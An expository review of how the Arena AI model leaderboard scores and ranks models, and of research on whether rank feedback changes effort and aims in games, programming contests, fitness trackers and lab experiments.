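# Do public AI model leaderboards change what developers and crowd raters optimise for? Evidence from rank feedback in games, contests and arenas

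## What an AI model arena is and what its leaderboard shows

An AI model arena is a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model and publishes a leaderboard ranked by score. The largest of these sites started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, was renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons and customers were paying for detailed results at a rate of $100 million a year. Arena claims tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October funding round that valued the company at $3.1 billion.

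Developers, the companies and groups that build the models, pay attention to the leaderboard. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founding paper, already described it as widely cited by leading developers. Seeing how their models rank may change what developers do. Researchers have studied rank feedback, which means telling people how they stand relative to others, mostly in games, contests and paid work. It might change how much work people put in or what they aim for, and there is far more evidence about how much work they put in.

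### A battle, from prompt to names

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes how a single comparison, called a battle, works. The visitor types any request, and Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". If neither answer stands out, the visitor can keep chatting with both models before voting. The models' names appear only after the vote. Arena then draws new models for the next prompt, even within the same chat.

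Chiang and colleagues had visitors compare two answers instead of scoring each one, because they saw no easy way to hold so many different people to one grading standard, and a comparison does not need one. Visitors who cannot pick a side can vote "tie" or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that "both are bad" made up 17.1% of about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all of them on models whose versions stayed fixed.

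According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Arena therefore excludes votes from the mode in which visitors choose two named models. It also drops votes where a model has revealed its identity and votes from users whose voting pattern looks statistically odd.

Since May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking has included votes from ordinary one-model chats that Arena converts into battles. When the trial began, Arena converted about one session in ten. Visitors in these battles can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote from this source is a preference for A or B. Arena found that these voters tended to favour the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the one they had just been chatting with. It now corrects the scores for both biases.

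Developers get rank feedback on their own models, while voters see only how the models they judge are ranked. Anyone can look up a developer's model on the public leaderboard, but for unreleased models Arena runs the battles under a code name and gives the developer the result privately. After each vote, voters find out which model they preferred, but Arena's description of the process doesn't mention scoring voters or comparing them with each other. Arena does tell them, in *How It Works*, that their votes shape the public leaderboards and that developers receive some of their feedback.

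### From votes to scores

The Arena score comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. It gives each competitor one number for strength and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their numbers. On Arena's scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a model with a 400-point lead has a predicted chance of 10/11, or about 91%. The 400 and the 1,000 points that Arena adds to each score are both conventions borrowed from chess ratings. Adding 1,000 doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap between two scores.

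Arena chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will score above C even if A and C have never met in a battle. Some pairs come up more often than others, and Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving each vote less weight the more likely its pair was to come up. A tie counts as half a win, or half a point, for each model, so the percentages from the formula are best read as shares of the points.

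Until December 2023, Arena used the standard Elo system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but Arena argued that it suits AI models less well because most of them do not change and the full record of battles is available at once. A developer can, however, alter a hosted model without renaming it. When Arena separated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had been counting as one, their ratings were 1,201 and 1,152, which implies a 57% win rate for the higher-rated version. Arena was unsure what caused the gap, but thought a change in its own users might partly explain it.

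### How much a place on the board means

Arena now has separate boards for coding, images, video, search and more. The Text board, which covers everyday chat, descends from the 2023 site. In the week to 6 September 2026, its top two models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,507 and Claude Opus 4.6, on its high setting, at 1,505, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings. A two-point rating gap gives the leader an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−2/400)), or 50.3%. Over a thousand battles, that is about 503 points to the runner-up's 497.

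By 22 November three Google models had moved to the top. The first leaderboard, in 2023, used the 4,700 votes that Arena collected in its first week. The November leaderboard used 9,241,799 votes and ranked 427 models. The scores below come from Arena's live leaderboard (Arena, 2026), and the win rates are calculated from those scores using the formula.

| Opponent of Gemini 4 Carbon (1st, 1,527) | Score | Gap | Expected win rate for Carbon |
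|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (3rd) | 1,512 | 15 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high setting (10th) | 1,501 | 26 | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much cheaper model | 1,436 | 91 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, a small model | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

The score separates strong models from weak ones, but the top ten differ very little. Someone who put a hundred questions to both the first- and tenth-ranked models would prefer the tenth model's answer about 46 times.

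Differences this small take many votes to detect. If two models met only each other, it would take roughly 9,500 battles to distinguish a 51.0% win rate from an even split at the usual 95% standard, and more than 100,000 for a 50.3% win rate. Arena therefore gives each score a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. The ranking code that LMArena published computes these intervals at the 95% level. In September, Fable 5 scored 1,507 ±5 on 27,189 votes and Opus 4.6 scored 1,505 ±4 on 72,099. Claude Fable 5.1, new that week, was third with 1,504 ±11 on 2,906 votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed.

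Arena uses the models' score intervals to calculate a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst place a model could plausibly hold. The best place is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above that model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of that model's interval. Two models tie if their spreads overlap. In September, Fable 5.1's interval ran from 1,493 to 1,515, and the intervals of all the other top-ten models extended above 1,493, so its true place could have been anywhere from first to tenth or lower. Spreads are much wider when there are few votes. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a December 2025 board with only 52,096 votes in total, lists the first-place model with a score of 1,503 ±47 from 179 votes and a rank spread of 1 to 38.

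Arena nonetheless sorts the board by raw rank, which is the order of the scores and allows no ties. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both show 1,512 in November, yet one is third and the other fourth. The founding paper used a rule that allowed ties, under which a model's rank was one plus the number of models clearly above it. By that rule, at least the top five in September would have shared first place. The present format gives developers a more precise ranking than the votes can support, so a team sees its model in third place when the votes show only that it belongs to the leading group.

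A model's rank can also change without any change to the model. Fable 5 fell from first in September to sixth in November as new entries came in above it, although its score dropped by only three points, well within its interval. The leaderboard ranks models, but the people who might react to it work for companies, which usually have several entries. In November, Anthropic held eight of the top fifteen places, Google four and Meta three. Some of those entries were the same model on different settings.

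### Boards and the responses to them

What an entrant learns also depends on how the organiser lays out the board. A top-N board shows everyone the same few leading entrants. A personalised board shows viewers their own rank and those just above and below, or ranks them within a chosen peer group. For example, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was twelfth in November. On a top-ten board, Meta would learn only that this model was not in the top ten. On a personalised board, it would see Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash one place above with the same score, 1,498, and Claude Opus 4.6 one place below with 1,496. Such small gaps would make a place look easy to gain or lose.

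Arena's Text board shows everyone all 427 models, so it is strictly neither a top-N board nor a peer-group list. Even the developer of the model in 300th place can find it there. Readers who see the ranking second-hand may see only part of it. The digest from IT之家, for example, lists the top ten and then the Chinese models in 12th, 20th and 22nd place, which effectively combines a top-N board with a peer-group list.

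People who learn that they rank lower than they had hoped may try harder to close the gap, or they may give up because the gap looks hopeless or the contest no longer seems worth the trouble. People who learn that they rank high may feel encouraged and keep working, or they may ease off because their position looks safe. All four responses are plausible in advance, and intuition doesn't help much in predicting which will dominate. They can also cancel out. If half of the people near the bottom work harder and the other half reduce their effort by the same amount, average effort does not change, and a study that reports only the average will find no effect.

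Whether a rank is good news also depends on expectations. Anthropic's Fable 5 ranked sixth out of 427 models, which would please most developers, but it had ranked first eleven weeks earlier.

### Effort and aim

Effort is the amount of work people put in, so trying harder, pressing on, slackening and giving up are all changes in effort. Researchers can measure it by counting replays of a game, contest submissions, ratings or hours. Aim is what the work is directed at, such as accuracy, speed, points or voters' approval. Effort and aim can change independently.

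Meta's launch of Llama 4 in 2025 is an example on the developers' side. The blogger Simon Willison noted that the version that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public. Entering a separate version looks more like a difference in aim than in effort, since at least some of the work went into a model for Arena's voters instead of the public one. Spending extra months on the model it meant to release would have been more effort towards the same aim. The episode doesn't show how hard Meta worked overall.

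For voters, effort includes the care they take as well as the number of votes they cast. Chen and colleagues describe the quality a voter perceives as depending partly on how closely they scrutinise the answer. A voter who starts checking each line of a mathematical answer is putting in more effort but still trying to pick the better answer, whereas one who starts asking the models which company made them, in order to vote for a favourite, has changed their aim. Arena's filter for revealed identities should catch some of those votes. Counting votes per visitor would not detect either change.

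## Natural experiments in games and programming contests

Sometimes a leaderboard breaks, or a site redesigns its ranking while thousands of people are competing on it. Researchers can then compare how people behaved before and after. This is a natural experiment, in which people face different conditions because of a change that wasn't made for research. One advantage over a laboratory experiment is that people are playing for their own reasons. The drawback is that other things usually change at about the same time, so it can be hard to tell which change affected behaviour.

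### A game that lost its leaderboard

Physicists at Aarhus University in Denmark made Quantum Moves, a game in which players move an atom through levels of increasing difficulty. The physicists feed the players' solutions into a computer search as part of their work to design a quantum computer. Players earn points for the quality and speed of each solution, and up to three stars per level.

The team launched a new version on 12 April 2016, to coincide with a paper in *Nature* on results from the previous version. More than 100 news outlets covered the paper, and 150,000 new players arrived within two weeks. At launch each level had a personalised board, which included the two players on either side of the viewer. The traffic overloaded the software, so the board loaded slowly at first and had stopped loading by the morning of 14 April. Early on 16 April the team put up a simpler board with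 only the five best scores for each level. A working personalised board returned on the afternoon of 26 April.

Pedersen, Rasmussen and colleagues (2017), in *Leaderboard Effects on Player Performance in a Citizen Science Game*, used the accident to compare 4,553 new players in three groups, one for each state of the leaderboard. Each group included only people who started playing in the six hours from the first midnight after that state took effect. The researchers counted a replay when a player stopped for at least half an hour and then came back, at any time up to 4 June.

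| Board | Window (midnight to 6 am) | New players | Replayed | Days from window to 4 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (loading error) | Friday 15 April | 1,875 | 8.6% | 50 |
| Top 5 | Sunday 17 April | 2,124 | 7.3% | 48 |
| Personalised | Wednesday 27 April | 554 | 5.6% | 38 |

Pedersen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of these rates. Because making three comparisons raises the chance of a fluke, they lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.017. The widest gap, between no board and the personalised board, narrowly missed that threshold. The percentages correspond to about 161 returning players out of 1,875 and 31 out of 554. Fisher's exact test, which they used, gives a p-value a little above 0.02 for those counts. Without a correction for the three comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.7 to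 5.3 percentage points.

The result is weak evidence of a difference, but it does not show that the boards made no difference. Pedersen and colleagues describe the study as unusually powerful for research on leaderboards, and it did have many players. However, only about 31 people in the personalised group returned, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile effect.

Even if the gap is real, the board may not have caused it. The later a group's window, the lower its replay rate. People who downloaded a physics game in the first days of press coverage may have been keener than those who found it two weeks later, when new players were arriving at less than a third of the earlier rate. The windows also fell on different weekdays, and the no-board group had 12 more days to come back than the personalised group. The extra days probably matter less, if most people who return to a game do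 so soon.

The label "no leaderboard" describes this group's first session, but not necessarily the rest of their play. The Top 5 board went up about 19 hours after the no-board window closed, so anyone who returned after that came back to a game with a leaderboard. Even in the first session, players saw a loading error, which is not quite the same as a game designed without a board.

Pedersen and colleagues also looked at fidelity, a measure of how closely the atom's final state matches the target. It differed significantly between the groups on ten levels (1 to 5, 9, 10, 13, 14 and 23). The personalised group generally trailed, while the other two groups each led on about the same number of levels. Seeing one's own rank could be discouraging, since neither of the other groups saw theirs, but the late arrivals could equally have been less interested or less able. The tests also compared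 solutions rather than players, so someone who tried a level thirty times counted thirty times, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

Replays measure effort. The game rewards speed as well as quality, so lower fidelity could reflect less care, less skill or a deliberate choice to give up some quality to finish faster and climb the board. Pedersen and colleagues did not compare the groups on speed, which might have helped show whether players were aiming for something different.

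In the abstract, Pedersen and colleagues rank having no leaderboard above the personalised leaderboard, and in some cases above the Top 5, and present this as a challenge to the assumption that leaderboards improve play. In the conclusion, however, they report no strong advantage for any of the three and call for controlled experiments. This more cautious reading fits the data better. Still, the game retained at least as many players without a leaderboard, which weakens the idea that leaderboards reliably bring players back.

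### Codeforces changes its colours overnight

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, gives its users chess-style ratings and colours their usernames accordingly. By 2015 ratings had drifted upwards, making the better colours easier to reach. On 1 October the site raised the boundaries between colours and added a new colour, cyan, between green and blue, which moved thousands of people to a lower colour even though they had not performed any worse.

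Deodhar, Babar and Burtch (2019), in *Falling from Digital Grace*, counted 7,874 demotions among 14,060 active users. They compared each user's activity in the last contest before the change with the first one after it, and used those who kept their standing to estimate what would have happened without a demotion. They estimated that losing a colour raised submissions by about 70%, a large increase in effort from unpaid users who were free to leave.

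However, demotion raised the share of users who took part at all by only 1.6 percentage points, and that estimate was not significant at the 5% level. The 70% figure comes from a statistical model that can use only people who submitted something in at least one of the two contests. The sample size implies about 3,400 such people, or roughly a quarter of active users; the rest sat out both contests, whether or not their colour changed. Deodhar and colleagues also looked at only one contest on each side of the change, so the extra effort may have faded within weeks.

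A bigger difficulty is that the colours also mark the border between Codeforces' two divisions, which have separate contests, as the site explained in its announcement. Comments below the announcement suggest that people rated between about 1,700 and 1,900 had just fallen from the first division to the second. They would now face easier problems and weaker opponents, and they might submit more solutions simply because they could solve more of the problems. Codeforces also changed its rating formula at about the same time. Deodhar and colleagues estimated a single effect of demotion, which does not separate people who lost only a colour from people who also changed division.

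Some evidence suggests that the change of opponents would matter by itself. *Motives, Gender, and Experience*, a study of 1,677 contestants in 38 matches on the rival site Topcoder, compares contestants just above and just below the border between that site's divisions. The two groups are almost equally skilled, but those above the border face much stronger opponents. The results confirm that people reduce their effort when their opponents are much more able. A Codeforces user who dropped into a weaker division might therefore have worked harder even if the colour of their name had stayed the same.

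Some users did care about the colour. One commenter on the Codeforces announcement felt "kind of empty" but resolved to become purple again. Another, who had reached the first division in the previous round, said the change was discouraging them from competing. If both reactions were common, they would partly cancel out in the average.

The recolouring also let researchers study how contestants choose whose code to check. During a Codeforces contest, participants can "hack" one another by finding an error in someone else's solution, which removes the solution and earns the hacker points. *May the Codeforces Be With You* (Becker, 2022) describes a later study in which the same three researchers examined who hacked whom. Contestants who had lost a colour attracted more hacks, especially from people ranked below them, and most of the additional hacks were less successful. Hackers appear to have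 chosen targets partly by colour, rather than looking only for bad code. Babar told Becker that this could draw scrutiny away from faulty submissions.

The division border complicates this result too, because some demoted contestants would have been facing weaker opponents for the first time. Still, it is a plausible account of how a status display could distort judgement, and it concerns evaluating others' work, which is closer to an arena voter's task than playing a game is. Babar suggests hiding contestants' identities in at least some contests. Arena already hides its models' identities until the user has voted.

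Competition can distort ratings even when the display doesn't change. On Threadless, a T-shirt design site, contestants score each other's entries. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) compares ratings within the same pairs of people when both had entered the same contest and when they had not. Being in the same contest raised the chance of a zero-star rating more for skilled raters than for less skilled ones. Contestants had something to gain from marking a rival down, an incentive that ordinary arena voters lack because they have no model in the competition.

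Displaying ranks can also make people cautious. A Codeforces user can keep their current rating by skipping the next contest, but risks dropping to a lower rank colour by entering it. In *Personal History Affects Reference Points*, Kurashima, Iwata and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of loss aversion was marked when people first crossed a threshold, gradually weakened as they crossed it again, and was stronger in people who had struggled to get there. Someone who stops entering contests may therefore be protecting a rank they value highly, but a count of submissions would show only a drop in effort.

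### More rivals and relative scores on Topcoder

Topcoder's contests offer cleaner comparisons than either of these redesigns, although the competition varied rather than the display. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) covers 2,775 contestants in 755 contests with cash prizes between 2005 and 2007. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Topcoder divided them at random into rooms, each with its own ranking and prizes, and used as few rooms as it could without putting more than 20 people in any of them. Room size therefore depended on chance differences in turnout. A contest with 100 entrants would have five rooms of 20, but one with 101 would have six rooms of about 17.

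Boudreau and colleagues expected the effect of extra rivals to depend on skill. In the model they used, a contestant chooses how good a solution to produce by weighing the possible rewards against the cost:

expected payoff = Σⱼ P(finishing in place j) × Vⱼ − δ(a) × b

Here Vⱼ is the value of finishing in place j, b is the quality of the solution, a is the person's skill, and δ(a) is the cost of each unit of quality, which is lower for more skilled people.

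A simplified example shows why extra rivals affect people differently. Suppose there is one prize and the most skilled contestant always wins it. Someone better than 80% of the field has a 2.8% chance of winning against 16 rivals and a 1.8% chance against 18. Losing about a third of their chance gives them much less reason to try. For someone better than 99% of the field, the chance falls only from 85% to 83%, so they are still the favourite and can work a little harder to stay ahead. A weak contestant had almost no chance to begin with, so extra rivals make little difference to them.

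The scores followed this pattern. When the number of people in a room rose from 17 to 19, the least skilled contestants showed no detectable change, those in the middle did worse and the most skilled did better. About 95% of the observations were at skill levels where the estimated effect was zero or negative. This pattern is a response to more rivals and is separate from the U-shaped response to rank in some randomised experiments. Boudreau and colleagues left out Topcoder's lower division, so even the "least skilled" contestants were fairly good by the site's standards.

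Boudreau and colleagues then used the fitted model to simulate larger changes. Increasing the number of people in a room from 14 to 25 lowered the average score by 41 points and raised the top score by 386. Relative to the average score of 271 in the data, the first effect is modest and the second is very large. Both figures are extrapolations, because the real rooms held between 15 and 20 people. In another simulation, they split the field into more divisions by skill. Scores rose near the top of each new division, where people now had a better chance of a prize, and fell near the bottom, where there was less competition from below. This suggests that a leaderboard that ranks people within a peer group would lead some of them to try harder and others to ease off, at least where prizes depend on rank.

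The study also gives weak evidence that rank mattered apart from the money. Only the top two in each room won cash, an average of $110 each. Yet in the model that best fitted the scores, the largest single step in reward came from finishing tenth instead of eleventh, and it was equal to 37% of the value of first place. Pride was not the only motive, because contestants also had a public skill rating to protect, which employers looked at.

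All of these contestants could see a live scoreboard and their rivals' names, colour-coded by skill. Random assignment therefore shows how people respond to more competition when they already have rank feedback, not how they would respond if Topcoder removed the scoreboard. Scores also combine skill with effort, so the study offers only indirect evidence of how hard anyone worked.

Tsvetkova and colleagues (2022) come closer to measuring effort in *Relative feedback increases disparities in effort and performance in crowdsourcing contests*. They compared Topcoder contests that scored programs on an absolute scale with contests that scored them against other people's submissions. Under relative scoring, top performers increased their effort, bottom performers reduced theirs, and the gap in results widened.

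This comparison is between scoring rules, not between contests with and without a leaderboard. Topcoder's *How To Compete In Data Science*, a guide to its longer contests, describes a standings page that shows every competitor's score and rank, and does not restrict it to one scoring rule, so contestants could apparently see where they stood in both cases. Under relative scoring, a rival's progress can also lower a contestant's own score. If a program earns 80 points and the best one earns 100, its relative score is 0.80. If the leader improves to 160, that relative score drops to 0.50 with no change to the program. The scoring rules were also not assigned at random, and problems that suit relative scoring may differ in other ways.

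The scoring rule could also change what competitors aim for. Topcoder's guide mentions one version in which a program's score depends on how many competitors it beats on each test case. A tiny lead on a test then counts as much as a huge one, so competitors benefit from looking for many small advantages. Tsvetkova and colleagues studied people's effort and performance, neither of which would reveal such a shift. Arena scores are also relative, since a model earns them only by beating other models.

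More recent work fits the finding that strong contestants gain most from competition. Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2026), in *When Rivalry Backfires*, examined 16,846 programmers on a contest platform that assigns people to groups at random. They define rivals as opponents with a shared history, such as people of similar skill who have often met in close contests. Facing more rivals improved performance on average, especially among skilled programmers, but harmed the performance of less skilled programmers and of those at risk of losing status. This is compatible with the surge of submissions on Codeforces, because people may perform worse when they risk losing status and still return afterwards to regain it.

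### Step counts among friends

Evidence from outside programming suggests the opposite about who benefits. Hydari, Adjerid and Striegel (2022), in *Health Wearables, Gamification, and Healthful Activity*, followed 516 students at an American university who wore Fitbit activity trackers between 2015 and 2017. About half joined a Fitbit leaderboard, which ranks friends by steps over the past seven days. Joining raised activity by an estimated 370 steps a day, or 3.5% (95% confidence interval roughly 36 to 705).

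That average combines opposite effects. The least active quarter of students gained 1,365 steps a day after joining, while the most active quarter lost 631. Boards had an average of 2.3 other active members. Hydari and colleagues suggest that an active student who joins one or two less active friends starts to see a lower step count as normal, while an inactive student sees that others do more and may feel answerable to them. Each additional active member added about 165 steps on average, and the benefit peaked at about eight members. Students who ranked first walked 578 more steps a day in the following week, and this increase was greater on larger boards. Joining increased the most active students' steps only if the board was larger or they ranked first on a board of more than four people.

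The design is weaker than Topcoder's random rooms because the students chose whether and when to join. A student who has just decided to get fit may both join a board and walk more. Hydari and colleagues therefore gave each student a separate trend over time and tested a false joining date a month before the real one, which produced no effect. Boards on which nobody else was active had no effect either. These checks make a burst of motivation before joining a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out one that began in the week the student joined.

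The result for ranking first is less convincing as an effect of rank, because a student who starts training for a race will probably both reach first place and keep walking more the week after. The contrast between active and inactive students has a similar weakness. Hydari and colleagues grouped students by their activity before joining, and people who have been unusually active or inactive tend to return towards their normal level with or without a leaderboard. This may explain some of the divergence, although it lasted for more than two months and there was no clear drift before students joined.

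If the pattern is real, it probably differs from the one in programming contests because of who people were compared with and what they gained from a high rank. Topcoder's best contestants competed against up to 19 others in their room, with money and a professional reputation at stake. The most active Fitbit users were often ahead of only two friends, so they could walk less and still come first.

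## Randomised experiments on players who see their rank

As with the Fitbit users, people who rank first usually differ from the rest in other ways, so they might behave differently afterwards even if they never saw a ranking. Experimenters can avoid this problem by leaving part of the ranking to chance or by choosing at random who sees a leaderboard.

### Breaking ties at random

In *First-place loving and last-place loathing*, Gill, Kissová and colleagues (2018) left part of the ranking to chance in an experiment with 306 students at the University of Oxford. Groups of 17 students worked through six paid rounds, each with three minutes of finding words in a grid of letters and three minutes of adding pairs of numbers. Each correct answer earned a point. Afterwards, 255 students learned their score and their rank among the 17, while the other 51 learned only their score. Everyone received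 £20 regardless of score.

Flat pay matters because rank is usually tied to money. A salesperson who hears that they are second may work harder because first place brings a bonus. In this experiment, a higher rank brought no extra pay. The laboratory also invited students at random from a large pool, so the students had little reason to build a reputation with one another.

Suppose two students in the same group both scored 86. Gill and colleagues broke the tie at random, so one might learn that they were 8th and the other that they were 9th. Since the two had performed equally well, any systematic difference between such pairs in the next round must come from the rank they received. The analysis also used students in different groups who had the same score in the first round but different ranks, because they happened to have stronger or weaker company. In simplified form, the model was:

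score this round = H(rank last round) + average for the tied students + personal characteristics + everything else

H is the response to rank. Gill and colleagues set its average over the 17 ranks to zero, so H shows which ranks bring out more effort than others, but not whether ranking people raises effort overall.

The response to rank was U-shaped. Coming first raised a student's next score by 21% relative to the average of 85.7 among students who saw their ranks, and coming last raised it by 13%. Coming 9th or 10th lowered it by more than 10%. In an earlier version of the paper, Gill, Kissova and colleagues (2016) reported that the effect fell steadily from 17th place to 10th, then rose from 9th to 1st apart from a small dip at 3rd.

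Students who saw their ranks also scored about 20% more on average than those who did not. Even those in the middle did better than the average student without a rank, so middle ranks were discouraging only compared with other ranks. The overall gain was measured against only three groups of students who received no ranks, but five of the six other flat-pay experiments that Gill and colleagues cite also found a substantial increase. Results were mixed in studies where pay depended on performance or people had a reputation to protect.

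The experiment provides much less evidence about the two ends of the curve than its size suggests. Only 350 observations involved a usable tie, and of those, five were of someone in first place and four of someone in last. Tied students were usually only a place or two apart, so the estimated gap between first and tenth comes from linking many small comparisons. A smooth curve fitted to all the ties shows a significant response to rank (p = 0.007), but the p-value rises to 0.051 without adjustments for age, sex, country of birth and subject. With only ties from within the same group, the curve keeps its shape but neither of its two coefficients is significant.

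Later experiments make the U-shape more credible. The Technical University of Munich describes two studies published in 2025 in which people learned that they held a particular place on an exercise leaderboard of 88. In the first, 1,585 people each saw one of 16 places, or about 100 people per place if the groups were equal. Those in the top four or bottom four places intended to exercise more than those in between. In the second, with 126 people, grip strength increased after a place in the top two or bottom two and fell slightly after 25th or 69th, though the fall was only marginally significant. The studies measured only intentions and a few seconds of effort, but they had far more people at the extremes than the earlier research.

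The Oxford students responded in much the same way whether they learned their rank privately or stood up to hear it in front of the group. The ranking did not have to be public to affect people, at least when they would never meet again.

These results concern effort, which Gill and colleagues measured by the score. Their design gave students almost no opportunity to change what they aimed for. Each task had its own three minutes, so nobody could neglect one to do better at the other, and a wrong answer earned nothing. An experiment by Hannan and colleagues (2013), which Gill and colleagues cite, suggests that this restriction matters. People performed better with public rankings than with private ones, but they also divided their time less efficiently.

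### A Top 10 board in a two-minute game

Lovász, Bat-Erdene and colleagues (2023), in *Competition, subjective feedback, and gender gaps in performance*, tested a leaderboard on 5,191 people who had clicked on a social media advertisement for a free online game. Players had two minutes to click on moving shapes that matched a target, and could then play again. A randomly chosen half saw a Top 10 board before and after each game. The game also showed players encouragement ("You can do it!"), praise ("Good job!"), trash talk ("Are you asleep?!") or no message, again at random.

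The averages below are the number of games per player in the first session.

| Message | No board | Top 10 board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 2.01 |
| Encouragement | 1.70 | 2.04 |
| Praise | 1.70 | 2.08 |
| Trash talk | 1.67 | 1.80 |

The leaderboard without any message raised the number of games played by about 17%. After adjustment for age, education and device, the increase was 0.46 games for men and 0.3 for women. Both increases were statistically significant, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

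Men and women differed more in their scores. With no message, the board raised men's best score by 6.8 points, from a baseline of about 26, and women's by a statistically insignificant 0.9. Weighted by the numbers of men and women, the average gain was about 2.7 points. Playing more games gives more chances at a high score, but the board raised men's scores by nearly five points in their first game, so extra attempts don't explain the whole gain.

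Lovász and colleagues conclude that a leaderboard alone helps men, while women also need positive feedback. The other groups in the experiment weaken both parts of this conclusion. Averaged over all four kinds of message, the board raised men's best score by about 3 points, less than half the headline figure, and its effect on women's was almost zero. Women who saw both the board and encouragement scored 3.2 points more than women who saw neither, but encouragement alone raised women's scores by 2.4 points, so the board added less than one point. Without statistical adjustments, the p-value for the difference between men's and women's responses to the board alone rises from 0.04 to 0.10. Gill and colleagues found no sign that men and women responded differently to their rank.

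Lovász and colleagues also recorded accuracy, meaning points per click, which rose among men and did not change among women. This measure could have revealed a change in what players optimised for, since accuracy should have fallen if the board had made them click wildly in the hope of a higher score.

Almost all of these players would have been outside the Top 10, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of seeing other people's high scores than about the effect of being in the middle or at the bottom. Lovász and colleagues split players into weak, average and strong thirds and found no significant effect of the board in any of them. However, they sorted players by scores that the board might have changed, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

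### Leaders, neighbours or everyone

Song, Han and Animesh (2021), in *How Am I Doing?*, compared a personalised leaderboard with a top-N leaderboard in a randomised field experiment on a digital platform. They concluded that the personalised one may raise engagement more, though engagement measures people's effort rather than what they aim for.

Two smaller studies used an absolute board, which lists everyone, instead of a top-N board. In *Absolute or Relative?* (Lessel, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2022), unpaid volunteers tagged 15 abstract pictures with the moods they conveyed. The researchers invented 15 opponents for each player. The absolute board showed the player and all the opponents, while the relative board showed only the opponents just above and below the player. Some volunteers had to use one of the boards and others could choose.

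The 18 people assigned to the absolute board entered an average of 65.9 tags, against 58.1 for the 16 assigned to the relative one. Lessel and colleagues were studying the effect of having a choice, so they did not test this difference. The 95% confidence interval calculated from their averages and standard deviations runs from about 12 fewer tags on the absolute board to 28 more, which is too wide to favour either design. Having a choice made no significant difference to the number of tags.

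Every tag in this task earned 100 points whether or not it suited the picture, so someone who cared only about rank could have typed any words that came to mind. Two judges rated the tags for quality on a three-point scale, and the average was 2.6 in every group, so neither board seems to have encouraged careless tagging more than the other. But there was no group without a board, and Lessel and colleagues had removed three people with very low-quality tags, along with others for reasons such as using the same tag on every picture. Those exclusions make sense in a study of choice, but they may have removed the people whose behaviour would have been most informative about a change of aim.

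More people chose the relative board when there were more opponents. After a tutorial with six opponents, 28% of those with a choice picked it. In a second study, whose tutorial showed 99 opponents, 58% did. Many said the shorter list gave a better overview or was less distracting. These are stated preferences, and people in the second study never did the main tagging task, so the results don't show that a relative board would have made anyone work harder.

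In *From top to bottom*, Bai, Hew and colleagues followed postgraduates through ten-week online courses. One course, with 24 students, used an absolute leaderboard, and another, with 26, used a relative leaderboard that showed five neighbours. The study was not randomised, and the courses had different subjects and teachers. Bai and colleagues divided each class into thirds by final position and compared the thirds on enjoyment, measured on a seven-point scale, and course grades out of 100. They did not compare the two leaderboards directly.

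| Final position | Absolute: enjoyment | Absolute: grade | Relative: enjoyment | Relative: grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 5.71 | 83.4 | 4.54 | 91.1 |
| Middle third | 5.29 | 83.8 | 4.94 | 76.4 |
| Bottom third | 4.70 | 82.6 | 4.84 | 68.8 |

On the absolute board, students at the bottom enjoyed the course less than those at the top but earned similar grades. On the relative board, grades differed significantly between the top and bottom students, but enjoyment did not. Bai and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole class pushed weaker students to catch up, while seeing only neighbours left them content. That is possible, but students earned their positions by taking part in the course, and diligent students tend to get better grades with or without a leaderboard. The top third on the relative board had also scored higher than the bottom third on the initial test (18 against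 10), although the difference was not significant in such small groups.

The students' comments suggest that the type of board may have affected what they aimed for. On the absolute board, many said they finished incomplete tasks or copied high-ranked classmates' online activity to earn points. Many on the relative board said they were more interested in improving on their own past work. The courses gave points for actions as small as opening a discussion or clicking a link, so students could have risen in rank without learning much, but Bai and colleagues did not check whether this happened.

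### Comparison with a similar player

A personalised board makes the next target look reachable. Colusso, Hsieh and Munson, in *Designing Closeness to Increase Gamers' Performance*, tested part of this idea by changing a target's label. They paid 425 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, a flat $1 to play Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird between pipes and scores a point for each one passed. Players had to complete one round and could then play as many as they liked. After each round they saw their score next to a target of 9, 17 or 196. Some saw the target labelled "Leader", while others believed it belonged to a player with similar experience. Both groups saw the same range of targets.

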